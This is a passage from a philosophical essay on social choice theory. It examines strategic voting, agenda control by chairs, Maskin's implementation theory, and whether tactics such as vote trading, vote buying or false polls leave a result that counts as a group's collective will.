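If strategic voting sometimes improves results, a rule that can be manipulated more often is not necessarily worse. The most common measure of manipulability, the Nitzan–Kelly index, is the share of all possible combinations of rankings at which some voter could gain from an insincere ballot. In Laiho's review, the Borda count usually scores badly on this index, plurality somewhat better, and the Hare method among the best. But the index counts helpful and harmful opportunities alike, and it doesn't measure whether people would use them. In experiments by Kube and Puppe (2009), which Laiho cites, people often failed to manipulate even in the simplest cases.

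In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measured what a strategic ballot can achieve by asking, for each voting rule, how many extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot it would take in the worst case to guarantee her a result at least as good as the one from her best strategic ballot.

In the earlier example of a Borda count with fifteen voters and four options, z beat x by 52 points to 51 on sincere ballots, and one voter made x win by moving x up and z down. Each extra copy of her sincere ballot would give x 3 points and z 2. One copy would tie them at 54, and two would put x ahead by 57 to 56. Her strategic ballot therefore changed the winner just as two extra sincere votes would have.

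Berker and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for the Borda count with four options. In general, the Borda figure is the number of options minus two, however many people vote. For plurality it is about half the electorate, and for the Hare method it is one less than the whole electorate. With 100 voters and four options, the figure is 2 for Borda, 50 for plurality and 99 for Hare. They also proved that no rule that treats voters equally and allows any option to win can guarantee a lower figure than the Borda count for electorates of every size.

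On this measure, the Borda count does best and the Hare method does badly, the reverse of what Green-Armytage found. The two studies are compatible because Green-Armytage estimated how often a group of voters could gain, while Berker and colleagues calculated the most that one voter could gain, measured in extra votes.

The figure for plurality is easy to misread. In the earlier example with 48 votes for A, 48 for B, 4 for C and ties going to A, one C supporter can elect B by switching to B. To get an equally good result with sincere ballots, she would need 45 more votes for C. The number is large because her sincere ballot achieves almost nothing, not because her strategic ballot counts for more than any other vote for B.

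The choice between such measures should depend on why manipulation is bad. Wollesen (2025), in *Descriptive assumptions and normative justifications in social choice theory*, argues more generally that theorists need to state the values behind their models, because people may accept the same condition for different reasons, and those reasons affect where it should apply.

People who object to strategic voting because it wastes effort should measure how much voters have to find out, while those who object because some voters are better at it than others should measure who gains. Those who object because it leads to bad results should exclude manipulation that improves results, and the C supporters' ability to elect B in the compromise case would then count in plurality's favour. Measuring the number of extra votes might appeal to people who think strategic voters have too much power, but it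 would mislead them in the plurality example.

### Whether a proceduralist can use these findings

A proceduralist can use this evidence to choose between rules, because better results are a good reason to adopt one. Averages over thousands of simulated elections are useful here because a group usually has to choose its rule before it knows what it will vote on.

She cannot use the evidence to decide whether a particular result is the group's will, because the group in the burial case did not adopt total satisfaction as a standard, just as it did not adopt head-to-head majority voting. In both versions of the case, the group's will is still B on the ballots-cast view and A on the sincere-ballots view, even though B is better for the group in the first version and worse in the second.

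Lehtinen advises people to look for the rules that give the best results when voters are strategic, not the rules whose results stay closest to the sincere ones. This advice is awkward for the sincere-ballots view, though not for the ballots-cast view. A sincere-ballots proceduralist who took it might adopt plurality rule because she expected strategic voters to improve on the sincere winner. She would be choosing a rule to define the group's will while hoping that the results would depart from that will. This is a strange reason to adopt a rule, but it isn't contradictory, since what a group wills may be bad for it.

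A group that wants intensity to count could instead have each voter score every option from 0 to 10 and elect the option with the highest total. On the sincere-ballots view, the group's will would then be B in the first version of the burial case and A in the second. But this rule is highly manipulable, as Lehtinen notes. In the first version, the three A supporters could lower their scores for B from 9 to 0, which would cut B's total from 47 to 20 and let A win with 30. The two B supporters could not counter this, because they had already given B the highest score and A the lowest.

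## Control of the agenda

In the burial case every voter had the same kind of ballot, so A's supporters could have responded with the same tactic. Power over the agenda is rarely shared so equally. One person or a small committee usually decides which options a group votes on and in what order. The principle of one person, one vote does not cover that power, so a chair with only one vote may still settle the result before voting starts.

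Neither the ballots-cast view nor the sincere-ballots view settles whether a chair's choice of options, or of their order, belongs to the group's procedure.

### The order of the votes

Suppose three voters must choose among a, b and c. Voter 1 ranks a over b over c, voter 2 ranks b over c over a, and voter 3 ranks c over a over b. Majorities of two to one prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. These majority preferences form a *cycle*, so every option loses to another in a pairwise vote.

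The chair puts a against b, and then the winner against c. If everyone votes sincerely, a wins the first vote with the support of voters 1 and 3, and c wins the second with the support of voters 2 and 3. Voter 3 gets her favourite. But voter 1, who likes c least, knows that a would lose to c in the second vote and that b would beat c. If she votes for b in the first round, b wins both rounds. She gets her second choice instead of her last, and voter 3 gets her last choice instead of her first.

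Voter 1's tactic is a form of compromising, and it defeats a chair who chose this order to help c. But a chair who expects voters to look ahead can choose a different order, so the tactic does not take away the chair's power.

| Order of voting | Winner if everyone votes sincerely | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| a against b, then c | c | b |
| a against c, then b | b | a |
| b against c, then a | a | c |

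The order of the votes decides the result whether the voters are sincere or strategic, because each option wins under exactly one of the three orders. Strategic voting changes only which order the chair should pick to get a given result.

It is hard to say that any of these orders distorts the group's will, since two of the three voters would prefer another option whichever one wins. The voters have a better complaint that one person decided the outcome by setting the order, when their combined preferences favored no option over the others.

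The political scientist Nicholas Miller (not the Miller who defended deliberation) explains in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) how far this power extends over sincere voters. He considers a committee that takes up options one at a time and puts each new one against the winner of the previous vote. An option that a majority prefers to each of the others wins in any order. If there is no such option, the winner always comes from the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options that all beat every option outside the set. Each member of the top cycle would win under some order. Entering late generally helps an option, because it has fewer rivals left to beat.

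The top cycle can include an option that everybody thinks is worse than another. In one of Miller's examples, relabelled here, three voters rank four options:

- voter 1 ranks x over y over z over w;
- voter 2 ranks y over z over w over x;
- voter 3 ranks z over w over x over y.

If the committee starts with z and considers y, x and w in that order, sincere voters replace z with y, y with x, and x with w. Two of the three voters support each change, but the committee ends up with w, which all three like less than z.

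The order of voting matters only when there is a cycle, and cycles seem to be fairly uncommon, although Riker thought they were almost universal. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that Adrian Van Deemen's survey of the research found cycles in about 9 to 10 per cent of 265 collective choices, and that a study by Malthe Munkøe found probable cycles in 4 of 97 selections of Danish mayors in 2009. In most votes, then, the order probably doesn't change the result as long as all the options are on the list. But the evidence is thinnest for committees, boards and cabinets, where a chair tends to have the most control.

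### McKelvey's theorem

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles can be much larger when policies vary in more than one respect, such as the level of tax and the level of defence spending. Each policy is then a point in a space, and each voter prefers policies closer to her ideal. Unless one point beats every other in a majority vote, which is rare, any point can be reached from any other through a chain of proposals that each beat the one before. A chair who controls the proposals could therefore get sincere voters to adopt any policy, including one far from what any of them wants.

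The simpler problem of dividing money shows how this can happen. Three people have £100 to share, and each cares only about her own share. They start with £33, £33 and £34. The first person, who chairs the meeting, proposes £66, £34 and nothing. She and the second person gain, so the proposal passes. She then proposes £99, nothing and £1, which passes because she and the third person gain. In two votes she has tripled her share, although the other two both prefer the original division to the final one.

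McKelvey's theorem proves that a suitable chain exists. To use it, a chair must know the voters' preferences, be free to make as many proposals as the chain requires, and face no rival proposals. The voters must also treat every vote as if it were the last, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*. The second person in the example gives up £33 to gain £1 because she does not consider what the chair will propose next.

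Riker took such results to mean that politics is generally unstable. Dowding notes that some scholars in Riker's tradition thought he had misread the results. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, for example, described them as facts about the formal properties of voting rules, not about how people behave. That seems right. The theorem does not predict that committees will keep moving from one policy to another, and most committees do not.

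### Voters who look ahead

If the second person in the money example foresees the second proposal, she will vote against the first. The original division then survives, and she and the third person vote down the proposal that would leave them with £1 between them.

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that such foresight limits any chair who must announce all her proposals in advance. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. The chair can obtain only options that the starting point does not cover. In the four-option example, z covers w, since z beats w and also beats x, the only option that w beats. A chair who wants w and starts from z therefore cannot get it. If x is her second choice, she can get x by proposing it first and y second. Voters know that if they reject x they will get y, and a majority prefers x to y.

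Banks, in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, worked out exactly which options can win under such agendas and found that the limit can be even tighter. But according to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, these reassuring results cover only agendas built from successive amendments, while legislatures and committees often use other kinds. When all types of agenda in common parliamentary use are allowed, the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters.

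Ali and colleagues drop a different assumption. Their chair chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, rather than announcing them all in advance. Suppose she ranks w over x over y over z, z is in force at the start, and there are three rounds. In the last round, she will propose her favourite among the options that a majority prefers to the one then in force. She would replace z with y, y with x, or x with w.

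The voters can work backwards from this. If they accept y in the first round, the chair will move them to x and then to w. If they reject it, she can use the two remaining rounds to move them from z to y and then to x. The first vote is in effect a choice between w and x, and voters 2 and 3 prefer w, so y passes, followed by x and then w.

All three voters foresee this result and would rather keep z. They cannot keep it because they cannot commit to rejecting later proposals. If z were still in force in the last round, voters 1 and 2 would accept y, so refusing the first proposal would not protect z.

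Ali and colleagues prove that a chair like this gets her favourite option from any starting point, given enough rounds, if every other option has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in the standard model when policies vary in three or more respects. It also holds whenever the chair can attach payments or local benefits to her proposals, in which case she needs only three rounds under simple majority rule. She may gain by bundling a simple question with unrelated ones, even settled ones, because this gives her more ways to build majorities.

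The result assumes voters who can reason several steps ahead without mistakes, so it does not predict what actual chairs achieve. It also depends on a deadline. In related models where the group can reconsider indefinitely, the chair has much less power. A chair who insists that a committee finish tonight may therefore be gaining power over the outcome.

### Adding and withholding options

A majority-preferred option wins whatever the order of voting, but only if someone puts it to the vote. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied officials who make a single spending proposal. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a level usually set by law, such as zero or the previous year's amount.

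Suppose the middle voter in a school district wants to spend £10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the officials' proposal would set the budget at £6 million, she will accept anything up to £14 million. Officials who want the largest possible budget can propose £13.9 million and win. If rejection would leave the district with no budget, they can propose £19.9 million. A majority would prefer £10 million to either figure, but the officials don't put it to a vote.

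There is no cycle in this case, and no voter can gain by voting strategically because there are only two options. Every ballot is sincere, so £13.9 million is the group's will on both the ballots-cast view and the sincere-ballots view, unless the proceduralist holds that a suitable procedure would have offered more choices.

Kurrild-Klitgaard gives an example from the impeachment of President Bill Clinton. The leaders of the House of Representatives refused to allow a vote on an alternative that, according to Kurrild-Klitgaard, they knew would pass.

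Whoever controls the agenda can change the result by adding options as well as by withholding them. In Dowding's drinks example, the organiser made beer beat coffee by adding four more alcoholic drinks, and the theologians reversed the result by reordering their ballots. The extra drinks mattered only because the vote used the Borda count. In a head-to-head vote, beer beats coffee by five votes to four on either list. The organiser's additions therefore made the majority's preferred option win, until the theologians reordered their ballots.

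Anyone who sides with the theologians must have some reason other than the majority's preferences. Dowding thinks the reason is that the theologians' refusal to drink alcohol deserves special weight, which no system of equal votes can give it. He would protect them with a right rather than a better voting rule. So some questions about the agenda are questions about what a majority should be able to decide.

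Miller describes a similar trick in elections. Sixty voters prefer L to R1 and forty prefer R1 to L, so L wins. R1's party then nominates a second candidate, R2, with the same views but slightly less impressive, so that everyone ranks R2 just below R1. Under the Borda count, R1 now wins with 140 points to 120 for L and 40 for R2. Like the theologians, L's supporters can undo the manipulation if they notice it in time and know how to respond. If they rank R2 above R1, R1 drops to 80 points and L wins.

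### Agenda control in practice

Charles Plott and Michael Levine both studied and practised agenda control. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about these. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Dowding calls what followed a clear case of successful manipulation and thinks it worked because the two men knew more than the other members.

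Plott and Levine went on to study the agenda's effect experimentally. Kurrild-Klitgaard credits Plott with demonstrating that an agenda-setter can produce almost any outcome in practice. Plott and Levine were more cautious, writing that controlling a decision through the agenda alone seemed possible within a range of circumstances whose limits nobody yet knew.

In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of proposals, and in some committees a chair chose the order. Chairs arranged the agenda in their own favour, but members still traded votes with them and punished them only weakly, apparently because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

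Riker's best-known historical case of agenda manipulation, which Kurrild-Klitgaard calls possibly his most controversial, concerns Abraham Lincoln and the US presidential election of 1860. Riker argued that Lincoln broke the Democratic Party's dominance by putting slavery on the political agenda. In a debate at Freeport, Illinois, in 1858, Lincoln asked the Democrat Stephen Douglas whether the settlers of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery. A "yes" would please Illinois voters and anger the South, and a "no" would do the reverse. Douglas said yes. Two years later the Democrats' northern and southern wings ran separate candidates, and Lincoln won with about 40 per cent of the popular vote.

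This is agenda control in a looser sense, since Lincoln raised an issue that divided an existing majority but did not chair the proceedings. Riker suggested that raising such issues might be the most common form of manipulation.

In a paper subtitled *Riker's Mistaken Accounts of Antebellum Politics*, Mackie rejected Riker's reading of the period. He also re-examined the rest of Riker's historical cases. Critics had counted only a dozen or so, drawn from nearly 3,000 years of politics. Dowding reports that in every case Mackie found either that the alleged manipulation did not happen or that the evidence for it was extremely weak. Dowding considers this the finest part of Mackie's book. *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009) quotes another reviewer, Don Herzog, who found Mackie's response "so devastating, so mortifying, that I stopped breathing when I read it".

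The Lincoln case looks weak as an example of manipulation. Americans had quarrelled over slavery for decades, so Lincoln hardly introduced the issue. He also would have won even if all the votes against him had gone to one candidate, because he had outright majorities in enough states to carry the Electoral College. A united Democratic Party might have campaigned better, but that is a guess. More fundamentally, a politician who gets people to vote on something they care about deeply has not obviously interfered with their will. Leaving slavery off the agenda would also have been a choice about what people voted on.

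Mackie went too far in arguing that nobody has ever shown agenda manipulation to have succeeded, because professional politicians are too canny to fall for it. According to Dowding, Mackie left out the flying club because he found the example distasteful, which is no reason to ignore it. There is also at least one plausible case among professionals. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes research by Mogens Pedersen on the Danish constitution of 1849, when a shrewd politician most likely killed a proposal for judicial review by adding an amendment designed to defeat it. Successful manipulation is probably rare among people who negotiate for a living and meet every week, but there is less reason to expect it to be rare in a club whose members meet once and have hundreds of options to consider.

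### When the result is still the group's own

Riker concluded that manipulated agendas leave election results without meaning. A proceduralist can ask instead whether the group gave the agenda-setter the power she used. If a committee's rules let the chair choose the order of votes, her choice is part of the committee's procedure, and the result is as much the committee's as any other. If she drops an option without authority, the result comes from a procedure the committee never adopted. A proceduralist can then deny that the result is the committee's will without assuming that the committee had a will before the vote.

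People often grant such powers for a purpose, and that purpose limits what they have granted. The organiser in the drinks example was supposed to find out what the guests wanted. If he chose the list to get alcohol for himself, he used his power in a way the guests had no reason to allow. It would be different if he had added the same drinks because he thought some guests might like them, even though the ballots and the result would have been identical.

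Giving a chair clear authority over the agenda is not always enough to make the outcome the collective will. The chair in the model by Ali and colleagues may have full authority to make proposals, but she gets her favourite option whatever the starting point. A group can let one person choose for it, as many clubs let a captain pick the team, but it would be misleading to call the captain's choice the outcome of a vote just because the members had approved it in three stages.

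A result has a stronger claim to be the group's own if members could have challenged the agenda. Suppose any voter in the four-option example could move, before the first proposal, to keep z and end the meeting. Everyone foresees that the meeting will otherwise end with w, and everyone prefers z to w, so the motion passes unanimously. This procedural right alone would be enough to defeat a chair who could otherwise get any outcome she wanted.

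The right is useful only to members who understand what is happening. A lack of protest, or even a large majority for the result, does not prove that members accepted the agenda. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (2013) models a legislature in which the same person sets the agenda twice. Legislators support the first proposal because they hope for a share of the benefits from the second, so they may approve it by a large majority, or unanimously, even if it benefits few or none of them. The setter loses some of this power if the rules limit her freedom to reward and punish, for example by guaranteeing certain benefits to everyone.

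A right to add options would solve the problem in the school district, since anyone could propose £10 million and a majority would choose it over £13.9 million. Under the Borda count, the same right would let each party nominate candidates like R2, and the result might depend on which party nominated more of them. A group that wants an open agenda therefore needs a voting rule that parties can't exploit by nominating extra candidates.

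Even these rights would not resolve the original three-voter cycle, in which all the options are already on the list. If the three voted on the order, they would be choosing indirectly among a, b and c, and a majority would again prefer some other order to whichever one they picked. If they drew lots for the order instead, each option would have one chance in three of winning, and voter 3 could not complain that the chair had chosen the result she liked least.

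## Which inputs and tactics belong to the procedure

If a chair drops an option without authority, the result comes from a procedure the committee never adopted. Voters can also depart from the adopted procedure, for instance by voting twice. The claim that a group's will is whatever its procedure produces therefore settles very little until the proceduralist specifies who may take part, what they may do, and whether they must vote according to their true preferences.

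### A rule and a game

A voting rule turns a list of rankings into a result. Gibbard's broader theorem was about *game forms*, which specify what each participant may do and what result follows from every combination of actions, but not what anybody wants. An auction is a game form, and so is a plurality election, in which the permitted action is to mark one name.

Vlek points out that a game form does not specify which action would be honest, so nothing in it counts as manipulation. Defining manipulation requires adding a function, σ, that matches each possible ranking with the action that honestly expresses it. If *g* is the game form and *s* is the list of everyone's actual rankings, the sincere result *f*(*s*) is *g*(σ(*s*)).

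Under plurality rule, people usually assume that σ maps each ranking to a mark for its top option. The votes could be counted in the same way with a different σ. If the ballot said "mark the candidate you prefer among those with a real chance", a C supporter in the compromise case who marked B would be answering honestly.

A group can therefore adopt a game without adopting any σ. If it has agreed only on how to count the marks, a strategic ballot is consistent with that agreement. But when the organisers of a prize tell the judges to rank the entries on merit, they make a σ part of the procedure, and a judge who ranks a strong entry low to help a favourite departs from it.

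### Designing for strategic participants

The economist Eric Maskin's work on *implementation theory* gives a good reason to doubt that strategy interferes with every procedure, even those that don't forbid it. Maskin (2007) explains in *Mechanism Design* that implementation theorists start with a goal and ask whether some game would achieve it when every player pursues her own interests.

In his example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their rankings depend on whether they care mainly about the present or the future. Alice and Bob know which is true, but the authority does not.

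| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| They care mainly about the present | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| They care mainly about the future | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that Alice and Bob both rank first or second, which means oil in the first situation and gas in the second. Suppose it asks them which situation they are in, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both situations, so she always says they are in the second. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always says they are in the first. They therefore always disagree, and the authority gets the right fuel only half the time.

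The authority does better with a game in which Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right.

| | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses Top | oil | coal |
| Alice chooses Bottom | nuclear | gas |

If they care about the present, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice can work this out, and she prefers oil to nuclear, so she chooses Top and they get oil. If they care about the future, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does. Bob prefers gas to nuclear, so he chooses Right and they get gas. In each situation the pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

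The authority gets the fuel it wanted because Alice and Bob act strategically. Choosing Top or Bottom is neither sincere nor insincere, so a proceduralist cannot test the outcome by asking what sincere actions would have produced.

Maskin proved in 1977 that a game can achieve a goal in this way only if the goal is *monotonic*. This means that if an option is the right result in one situation, it must still be right in any second situation where nobody prefers an alternative that she didn't already prefer to it in the first. Suppose the game ends with that option in the first situation because nobody could get a result she likes better by changing her action. In the second situation, the results each person could reach by changing her action are still no better for her, so the game can still end with the same option.

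The sincere plurality winner fails this test. In the compromise case, A wins on sincere ballots. Suppose the six C supporters come to prefer B to C, still rank A last, and nobody else changes. No voter has moved A below another candidate, yet B now wins by 52 votes to 48. The Borda winner fails too. If three voters rank A over B over C and two sincerely rank B over C over A, B wins by 7 points to 6. If those two come to prefer A to C, B is still their favourite, but A wins by 8 to 7. So no game of Maskin's kind can reliably give strategic voters the result that sincere voters would get under plurality or Borda.

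Maskin showed that with three or more people, a monotonic goal is achievable if it also selects any option that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. A group whose rankings always yield a majority-preferred option could make choosing that option its goal, since this goal meets both conditions. A third person helps because the game's rules must penalize anyone who departs from the expected play, and with only two players it may be hard to tell who did.

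These results assume that the players know one another's preferences, which is more plausible for Alice and Bob than for an electorate. They also assume that the players take only the actions in the game, so planning for strategic choices does not by itself account for bribes. For example, when Alice cares about the future, she would get her favourite, nuclear power, if Bob chose Left. He ranks nuclear power last, so he will not choose Left unless he gets something in return, but she could offer to pay him.

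### Three positions

A *permissive* proceduralist counts any result that people reach within the rules as the collective will. Much of the case for this view comes from Dowding and van Hees, who describe voting mechanisms as "games and not simply procedures for tracking some truths" about what voters want. People who play a game accept the result because they accepted the rules, and nobody has to know what they were thinking. Dowding and van Hees also cite a 1977 finding by Nicholas Miller that, when a group votes proposals up or down one after another, strategic voting by everyone can lead to a result that some members like better than the result of sincere voting and none likes less. It would be odd to deny that such a result is the group's will just because its members voted strategically.

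Dowding and van Hees do not go quite as far as the permissive proceduralist. They welcome the possibility of manipulation but add that one can still condemn particular instances of it.

A *sincerity-requiring* proceduralist counts a result as the collective will only if sincere ballots would have produced it. This fits the idea that people hold votes to find out what they want. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) offers some support. *Voting Theory and Fair Division* quotes his complaint that strategic voters turn an election into a game of skill, when it should be "a real test of the wishes of the elector". He thought the wishes of the majority should decide, rather than those of the people who happen to play best. But his argument does not always favour the sincerity requirement, because in the compromise case the majority gets its wish only because three people vote strategically.

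A *conditional* proceduralist counts a result if it meets three conditions:

1. every input came from an entitled person who controlled it;
2. the tactics people used were open to all;
3. nobody broke a rule or a stated instruction.

She argues that a vote is something the members of a group do together. The result is theirs if they produced it themselves, on equal terms and in the way they had agreed. These conditions don't require people to vote for their favourites, but a group that wants sincere ballots can ask for them, and sincerity then becomes part of the agreed way of voting. In that case she agrees with the proceduralist who requires sincerity about which ballots are acceptable. The principle of fair play also supports her view, since a voter who ignores the instruction takes advantage of those who follow it.

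Taken literally, the conditional proceduralist's requirements would disqualify almost every national election, because somebody usually manages to vote twice. Courts have a sensible way of dealing with a similar problem. Monaghan (2022) notes in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism* that a convicted defendant can have the verdict overturned by showing that her lawyer's incompetence caused the conviction. The conditional proceduralist can likewise say that a breach undermines a result only if it may have changed the winner, so twelve double votes do not matter if the winner leads by 10,000.

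### Seven tactics

The three positions give different answers about the seven tactics below. The table assumes that the tactic replaced the sincere winner with another option.

| Tactic | Permissive | Sincerity-requiring | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising | Counts | Does not count | Counts, unless voters had instructions to be sincere |
| Burying | Counts | Does not count | Counts, unless voters had instructions to be sincere |
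| Vote swapping | Counts, unless banned | Does not count | Counts, unless banned |
| Legislative vote trading | Counts, unless banned | Does not count | Counts, unless banned |
| Publishing a false poll | Counts, unless banned | Does not count | Doubtful |
| Buying votes | Counts, unless banned | Does not count | Does not count |
| Voting twice | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

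A proceduralist who requires sincere votes has trouble with ordinary elections. If tactical voters changed the winner in a parliamentary seat, she has to say that the new member does not represent the voters' will, even if most of them preferred that member to the candidate who would have won under sincere voting. She can reply that this is a reason to adopt a better rule. Handby, in *Normative Assessments of Strategic Voting*, argues that any judgement of strategic voting should take account of the possible measures against it. That seems right, and it weakens her reply, because a group can reduce strategic voting by changing its rule, but no acceptable rule for three or more options always makes sincere voting safe.

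Burying is harder for the other two, because in the burial case they both say that the group willed B, which three of the five voters like less than A. The conditional proceduralist can answer that A's supporters had the same ballots and could have used the same tactic. She has to add that if the five were judges instructed to rank on merit, identical ballots would not have expressed the panel's will. Organisations often make an act valid or invalid by stating a requirement in advance, and it is hard to see why voting should be different, though some people will find it strange that so much depends on an instruction.

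*Vote swapping* is an agreement between voters in different districts to vote for each other's choice. Suppose A and B are level in one district, where C has no chance, and A and C are level in another, where B has no chance. Priya, who supports C, lives in the first district, and Tom, who supports B, lives in the second. She promises to vote for B if he votes for C. Each gives up a vote that could not have helped their own choice win and gains one where the race is close.

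Priya's neighbours might object that Tom, who has no right to vote in their district, has influenced who represents them. The conditional proceduralist can reply that Priya decided how to cast her own ballot, just as she would have if Tom had persuaded her. This is mostly convincing, although Tom offered her something in return, unlike in ordinary persuasion. If the ballot is secret, neither can check whether the other kept their promise, so both control their votes until they cast them.

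Suppose three legislators vote on two projects, each sponsored by a different member. Each project gives its sponsor a gain of 4, the other sponsor a loss of 1, and the third member a loss of 4. If everyone votes sincerely, both projects fail by two votes to one. If the sponsors engage in *legislative vote trading*, each voting for the other's project, both pass. Each sponsor then gains 3 and the third member loses 8, so the three are worse off in total.

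This outcome may still count as the will of the legislature, because the tactic was open to all three members, even though one of them did badly out of it. The third member could have offered to vote for one sponsor's project if that sponsor opposed the other. The sponsor would then have gained 4 instead of 3, and the third member would have lost 4 instead of 8. A proceduralist who requires sincerity rejects the original trade, but she must also reject trades that benefit the group as a whole. If Riker was right that vote trading is common, then on her view many laws do not express the will of the legislature that passed them.

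Vote buying is a problem for the permissive proceduralist. She can reject it where the rules ban it, but where they are silent, she has to accept that someone who pays 51 of 100 voters £20 each has bought the group's will for £1,020. She might reply that the group should have written better rules, and that politicians win votes with promises of tax cuts anyway. But people receive a tax cut however they voted, so they can still weigh it against everything else, whereas a vote buyer pays people only for voting a particular way.

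The conditional proceduralist rejects vote buying even where it is legal. A voter who sells her vote has chosen to do so, just as Priya chose to swap hers, but the buyer ends up directing 51 votes as well as any vote of her own. Priya and Tom each gave up the direction of one vote to gain the direction of another. Vote buying is also open only to people with money to spare. If some sellers take the money and then vote as they like, they have kept control of their votes, and their ballots should count.

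Everyone rejects voting twice when it defeats the sincere winner. But a proceduralist who requires sincere votes has trouble when voting twice restores the sincere winner. Suppose three C supporters in the compromise case have switched to B, so that B leads A by 49 votes to 48. Two A supporters then vote twice, and A wins by 50 to 49. A would have won on sincere ballots, so her position implies that the fraudulent result is the group's will.

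She can defend this by saying that the collective will depends on one ranking from each person. The fraud then happened to match that will without creating it, and the authorities should annul the election for other reasons. Her answer is consistent, but it means that people can no longer tell from the collective will whether to let a result stand.

### A false poll

Suppose the three C supporters in the compromise case plan to switch to B because honest polls show A just ahead of B. A's campaign then invents a poll showing B ten points ahead. The three decide that B is safe and stay with C, and A wins by 48 votes to 46. Unlike in the table's case, every ballot is sincere and the sincere winner has won. The sincerity-requiring proceduralist has to accept the result. The permissive proceduralist accepts it too, unless the law bans false polls.

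Dowding and van Hees call deceit of this kind "a problem of social life itself" and not really a problem of democracy, since it can work even with two candidates. For example, someone who agreed with Bush on many issues in 2000 but doubted his competence might have voted for him if she thought Gore was sure to win. But even if no voting rule can prevent such lies, it does not follow that a result obtained by lying counts as the group's will.

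Dowding's later work with Oprea is more useful for this case. They hold that a speaker who influences someone by giving her reasons avoids manipulating her only if he meets two conditions. He must also regard them as reasons for the conclusion, even if other considerations weigh more with him. He must also intend to give true and relevant information and not to hide what bears on his intentions. A large lead for B would be a good reason to stay with C, so A's campaign meets the first condition. It fails the second because it knows the figures are false.

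On this account, the campaign that invented the figures is responsible for the manipulation. A newspaper that printed them in good faith would not have manipulated anybody, and neither would a pollster who reached the same figures through an honest mistake, even though the ballots and the result would have been identical.

Dowding and Oprea explain when influence is manipulative, but they are not explaining when an election result should stand. A conditional proceduralist can connect the two questions through her requirement that people control their inputs. The C supporters chose which box to mark, but A's campaign misrepresented the one fact their choice depended on. This seems to have reduced their control, though less than if somebody had filled in their ballots for them.

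However, if every misleading claim invalidated a result, hardly any election would be valid. Dowding and Oprea treat manipulation as a matter of degree, and control probably is too. In this example the lie clearly changed the winner, so the case for calling the result the group's will is weak. In a real election, it is rarely possible to show that a lie changed the winner. A group worried about false polls would do better to ban them in advance, because the third condition would then give a clear answer.

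Campaigners can keep votes from a rival without lying. Dowding and van Hees report evidence that Bush supporters helped Nader get on the ballot in some states in 2000 and 2004. If they did this openly and legally, the conditional proceduralist has no objection, because the Bush supporters gave Nader's supporters a real option, and those voters could still choose Gore.

### Procedures that fail predictably

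A procedure can also be so easy to abuse, or so badly suited to its task, that people should not trust its results even when nobody can identify a specific breach in a particular vote. Monaghan makes this kind of argument about legitimacy, the permission to exercise political power.

Many proceduralists believe that a good procedure can make even a mistaken decision legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund compares democracy with a jury. He argues that jailers should carry out a verdict even though juries are sometimes wrong, because otherwise they would be substituting their own judgement for the court's. Estlund asks only that the procedure do better than chance. Monaghan thinks this is too little, because nobody would accept convicting people with a weighted coin that gave the right verdict in 50.01 per cent of trials.

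Monaghan also argues that general reliability is not enough. The Mercator map is a good guide to whether Germany is larger than Belgium, but not to whether Greenland is as large as Africa, because it enlarges land far from the equator. Someone who relies on it for the second question has little or no justification for her answer, however well the map works elsewhere. Procedures can likewise fail predictably, either because their design does not suit the task or because people feed in the wrong material, as when a judge has taken a bribe. Monaghan concludes that a procedure confers no legitimacy on the results of such failures.

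A strict proceduralist about the collective will cannot simply adopt this argument, because Monaghan is writing about procedures meant to reach an independently correct result, such as convicting the guilty. If there is no prior fact about what a group wills, its procedure cannot produce a wrong result.

A procedure can fail by its own standards. Suppose a club of 80 members votes through an online form that anyone can submit repeatedly, and it receives 200 responses. Nobody can tell which ones are duplicates. The members agreed to one vote each, but the form was never likely to ensure that. The conditional proceduralist can deny that the result is the club's will without knowing what the members wanted or who cheated. A well-run election in which a few double votes slip past the checks is different, because the organisers took reasonable care to follow the agreed procedure.

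Monaghan's point about design helps with burying. The Borda count may work well for a panel of judges who can be trusted to rank on merit, but very badly for a contest between two hostile factions. If the factions bury each other's candidates and elect someone whom nearly everyone dislikes, the conditional proceduralist may have to call that the group's will, since nobody broke a rule. But she does not have to say that anyone should obey it. The organisers could have foreseen the failure, which is a reason to deny the result authority.

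The word "predictable" needs a limit, because almost any failure looks predictable afterwards if one describes its circumstances in enough detail. Monaghan sees a related danger in treating each set of circumstances as a separate procedure, since every decision would then come from a one-off procedure that was either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. A reasonable limit is to count only failures that the organisers could have foreseen and prevented without undue burden.

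### Whether the conditions come from outside

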